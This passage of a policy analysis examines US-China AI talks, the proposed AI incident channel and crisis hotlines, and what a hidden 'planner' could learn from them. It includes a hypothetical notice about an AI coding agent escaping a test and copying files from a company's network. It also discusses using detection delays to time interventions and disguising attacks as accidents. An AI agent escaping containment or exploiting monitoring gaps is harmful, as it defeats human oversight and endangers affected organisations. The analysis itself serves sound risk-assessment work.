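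The US and Chinese governments held their first AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Hass called it "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome. Later that year, they agreed that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the meeting with that agreement. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

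In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but the first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it.

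The presidents met in Washington a few days later. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that they agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. UA.News' *US and China discuss AI framework ahead of Xi-Trump meeting* reports that technical teams were working on the details in October.

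After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue session would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it did. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

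### What governance views reveal

Governance talks are partly about how each government thinks. A planner could use such views to answer four questions.

The first is who decides, which is partly public. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that Trump's June order on advanced AI gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, and only a consultative role to the standards agency NIST. But a foreign official who knew only the formal responsibilities could misjudge who was in charge. In November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

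China's arrangements are also hard to interpret. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, and He Lifeng is responsible for the economy, but that doesn't show who in Beijing would take charge if an AI system attacked a power grid. If a Chinese negotiator mentioned that a particular ministry would have to approve any reply, a planner would learn something missing from the official statements.

A planner might also want to know what a government fears. Bessent said in May that the talks aimed to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Edelman said Chinese participants worry about AI-assisted bioterrorism and have said the technology is moving faster than their government. A planner that knew officials were mainly watching for terrorists could try to disguise the start of an intervention as a terrorist attack to misdirect the response.

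Knowing what a government would trade is more useful for pressure than for sabotage. Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling it none. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China could exchange information on incidents, evaluation methods and red-teaming if the exchange was reciprocal, but would not accept being "folded passively" into reviews designed by the United States. These positions are public, but a private remark about which of them was negotiable would help a planner decide which rivals it could stop by agreement and which it could stop only by force.

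Finally, private policy can differ from public statements, and people who attended the talks know how firm each agreement was. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Bessent said the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, but that the agreement appeared in no written statement. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.) The White House had said in September that the two leaders agreed to use this term, but the Chinese foreign ministry's own account still called the technology AI.

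China's answer to a question about the September deal was similarly incomplete. A foreign reporter asked whether the new mechanism reflected American ideas more than Chinese ones, since it was narrow and China had long favoured broad multilateral cooperation. According to Sputnik's Chinese-language service, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. His reply doesn't show whether Beijing would call Washington first in an emergency or wait for wider consultations. The planner would want to know, because those consultations might take days.

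Asking about any of this is very weak evidence of a hidden purpose, because diplomats are supposed to find out what the other government thinks, and most would report the answers home.

### A hypothetical incident notice

An incident notice is a more specific disclosure because it describes something that went wrong. It is meant to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asked how either government would assure the other that it wasn't attacking if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

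The two governments have not published a format for these notices. Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the public statements don't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

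The notice below is therefore hypothetical. China sends it to the United States at 11:00 after an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese developer. All times are in the same time zone.

| Field | Entry | How it helps an honest receiver | What an adversary could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The agent escaped at 02:00; staff noticed at 06:30 | Narrows the search through computer logs | The developer needed four and a half hours to notice |
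| System | An unreleased coding agent from a named developer | Shows which traces to look for | What the developer is working on |
| Effect | The agent entered an American shipping company's network and copied files | Lets officials warn the company and others like it | What the agent can do against real defences |
| Cause | A software update left a firewall open | Lets other developers check for the same mistake | How the developer contains its agents, and where that failed |
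| Response | The developer cut off the agent at 07:15 and then told its ministry | Shows that the intrusion is over | Who can stop an agent, and how fast |

The times are probably the most useful part for a planner. Four and a half hours passed before anyone noticed the agent. Staff then took 45 minutes to stop it, and the government sent the notice three hours and 45 minutes later, nine hours after the start. A planner could infer that a three-hour intervention might be finished before anyone noticed it.

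China could leave out the time of the escape, but American officials might still be able to estimate it from the shipping company's logs. If the logs show that the agent arrived at 03:10, the officials can work out that the developer took at least three hours and 20 minutes to notice the escape. Leaving out the time therefore works best when the incident never reached the receiver's computers, but then the receiver also has less need for a notice.

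One notice would be a poor guide to the next emergency. The developer may have been short-staffed that night, and it would presumably fix the firewall. The delay also reflects how a company monitored its own test, and a government may watch its critical systems more closely. A government can report only the incidents that somebody notices, so if the quietest intrusions go undetected, the reported delays will make its defences look better than they are. A planner would learn more from ten notices, particularly about how long officials usually take to admit an incident after learning of it.

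To limit disclosure, a sender could at first report only which foreign systems the agent reached, when, and whether it was still active, then explain the cause once the developer had fixed it. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, proposed a similar approach he called "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Under it, the governments would begin by sharing limited information about incidents, including what was already public, before negotiating detailed rules on disclosure.

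Follow-up questions would be harder to judge. An American official who asked which internet addresses the agent had used would need the answer to clean up the damage. An official who asked how staff had first noticed the agent might want to improve American monitoring or avoid Chinese monitoring. The second question would be slightly stronger evidence of reconnaissance, but many honest engineers would ask it too.

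A planner inside a government could also use the channel to deceive, by describing the first stage of an intervention as an accident and promising that engineers were dealing with it. The other side might then wait. An honest sender would say the same thing after a real accident, so the receiver would need some way to check, which again means asking for more detail.

### Whether anyone would answer

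Earlier crisis lines have a discouraging record. American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Kimmel writes that during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call on a phone line set up for such crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have rarely used it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Military officials held new talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. They have also been working on an agreement to prevent accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because views differ within the US administration,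 according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

A planner could learn from this public history that a call might go unanswered for political reasons. A working AI channel would provide newer and more precise information. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular test calls would be a sensible way to build that habit. They would also show how long the other side takes to answer at different times of day, but without them the two governments would only find out whether the line works during a real emergency.

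### Jeannette Chu's defence of the talks

In July 2026, Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defended the talks partly as a way to learn about China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her remarks at an Asia Society event in San Francisco. Chu called dialogue "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. She argued that if Americans shut themselves out, they would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

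There is no sign that Chu knew of any hidden plan. She was speaking publicly, as a former official, about why dialogue serves American national security. But if someone later exposed an American plan to disable Chinese AI, people would probably remember her remark and could interpret it in two ways.

Chu may have been describing what every government already expects. Officials listen for useful information and report it home, and Edelman described learning about trajectories as part of an expert dialogue's purpose. Chinese officials presumably prepare for meetings expecting the Americans to do this, and do it themselves. If so, exposing a plan would change little about how China saw the talks, because China had never thought the Americans were there only to help.

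The remark could also be read as an admission. Its mention of vulnerabilities and exploiting them is close to a definition of reconnaissance. After an exposure, a Chinese official could quote it to argue that the Americans had never seen the talks as mainly about safety, and many people would find this convincing.

The remark is very weak evidence. A supporter of dialogue who wants to persuade sceptical Americans has good reason to say that the United States benefits from it, whether or not a plan exists, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. The US embassy's description of a 1997 workshop with Chinese nuclear scientists as an "inroad" had a similar explanation. People who defend exchanges with a rival often have to show their own side what it gains, so honest supporters will make many such remarks.

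But an exposed plan would still matter, even if China expected ordinary intelligence gathering. China may accept that American negotiators will use what they hear to set export controls or strengthen American defences, but it has not accepted that they might use it to choose which Chinese AI projects to destroy. Chinese officials could therefore be furious about why the Americans had collected the information, even if the collection itself didn't surprise them. They would also have reason to review the talks, to work out which of their defences to change.

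### Which topics experts think could work

Jay Kimmel, the former diplomat who discussed Plan A, surveyed two groups of experts in 2026 about what an official AI dialogue could cover. One group had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other was involved in current Track II work on AI safety. Both rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

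Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the experts with official experience rated only nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software as more than 50% feasible. The Track II group was more optimistic about almost every topic. The topics that scored highest on feasibility and value combined were AI's role in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. Kimmel doesn't say how many people answered, so small differences between topics may not mean much.

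Topics that are feasible for the two sides to discuss can still reveal a lot. The two sides might tell each other about unfixed flaws in open-source software so that they could fix them together. Because both countries run the same software, each could exploit those flaws against the other until they were fixed. A discussion of AI and nuclear weapons could touch on who has the authority to order a response to an attack, though both governments would presumably guard that information closely.

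Biological misuse looks like a better starting point. Information about preventing AI-designed pathogens is unlikely to help anyone disable a rival's data centres, although a participant might still reveal what an unreleased model can do. Sharing information about non-state actors carries a risk somewhere in between. In the Brookings essays, Chan suggests that the United States and China share information about people who have tried to misuse AI models, including examples of their prompts and the models' answers. Any prompts that worked would also show how to get past a model's safeguards.

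Chinese commentary gives some support to Kimmel's warning that China may see proposed deals as covert containment. He cites a recent op-ed in Chinese state media claiming that the United States had conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. In December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region.

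If an American plan to disable China's AI came to light, Chinese officials could conclude that the proposals for limits on AI had been part of it, since slowing China's AI and disabling it would seem to have the same goal. They could conclude this even if the people who wrote the proposals had known nothing about the plan. Kimmel reports that American critics think China prefers drawn-out negotiations that leave things as they are. If a Chinese plan were exposed, these critics could take it as confirmation that China had been buying time, but they would be accusing China of deception rather than reconnaissance.

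### The accusations of model copying

The two governments already accuse each other of misusing access to AI. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, The Straits Times reported. The firms, which included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless".

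The accusation was about distillation, not anything shared in talks. A company can distil a rival's model just by using it on a large scale, and does so to build a better product, not to disable the rival. Even so, the accusation shows that each side watches how the other uses its technology. By naming six firms, the Americans also revealed to China some of what they had noticed, or believed they had.

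China has raised suspicions of its own. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Xiao adds that Bessent had floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies before the talks resumed.

Bessent and He Lifeng met less than two weeks after the US publicly alleged theft, and their governments agreed on the incident channel soon afterwards. This is some evidence, though not very strong, that the talks could survive an exposed plan. Governments have long experience of disputes over stolen technology and can respond with sanctions or trade restrictions, but a plan to destroy the other side's most advanced AI would be much closer to preparing for war.

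### What Chinese scholars have proposed

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, leads the Chinese side's public discussion of the Brookings dialogue alongside Edelman. In her September article, she criticises Washington for saying it wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls. She also criticises Beijing for not publicly setting out an agenda, which leaves the United States to shape much of it. An American planner would benefit from that imbalance, because whoever writes the agenda has more influence over what the other side has to talk about.

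Xiao recommends starting with emergency contact points between the relevant agencies. Her colleague Sun Chenghao told The Straits Times that contact points, emergency procedures and a shared way of classifying incidents would help establish the facts early in a crisis. A planner could use a list of contacts to work out whom to mislead or distract, although the channel needs such a list to work.

Xiao also makes a more sensitive proposal, that the two countries reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents by identifying protected categories of critical infrastructure. A category such as "hospitals" reveals almost nothing, but if negotiators argued about borderline cases, such as a power station that supplies both a city and an AI data centre, they could reveal which systems their governments most wanted to protect. Keeping to general categories could reduce this risk, but an AI agent or its operator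 might then not know whether a particular target was protected.

In the Brookings essays, Qi Haotian, a Chinese member of the dialogue, also suggests starting small, with similar safety practices adopted in parallel, limited technical exchanges and scenario exercises at Track II meetings. Qi argues that these steps would build confidence without "excessive political or security exposure". Parallel practices reveal the least, because each country can follow them without showing the other how. Scenario exercises could reveal more than Qi seems to expect. If participants act out a response to a runaway AI agent, former officials may show from habit whom they would call and what they would wait for before acting.

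Xiao also worries about the experts who join these talks. Governments have the authority to manage a crisis, but much of the knowledge about advanced AI is in companies and universities, so officials need experts' help. She writes that researchers should be able to join good-faith discussions without worrying that this will make it harder to travel or work with foreign colleagues later.
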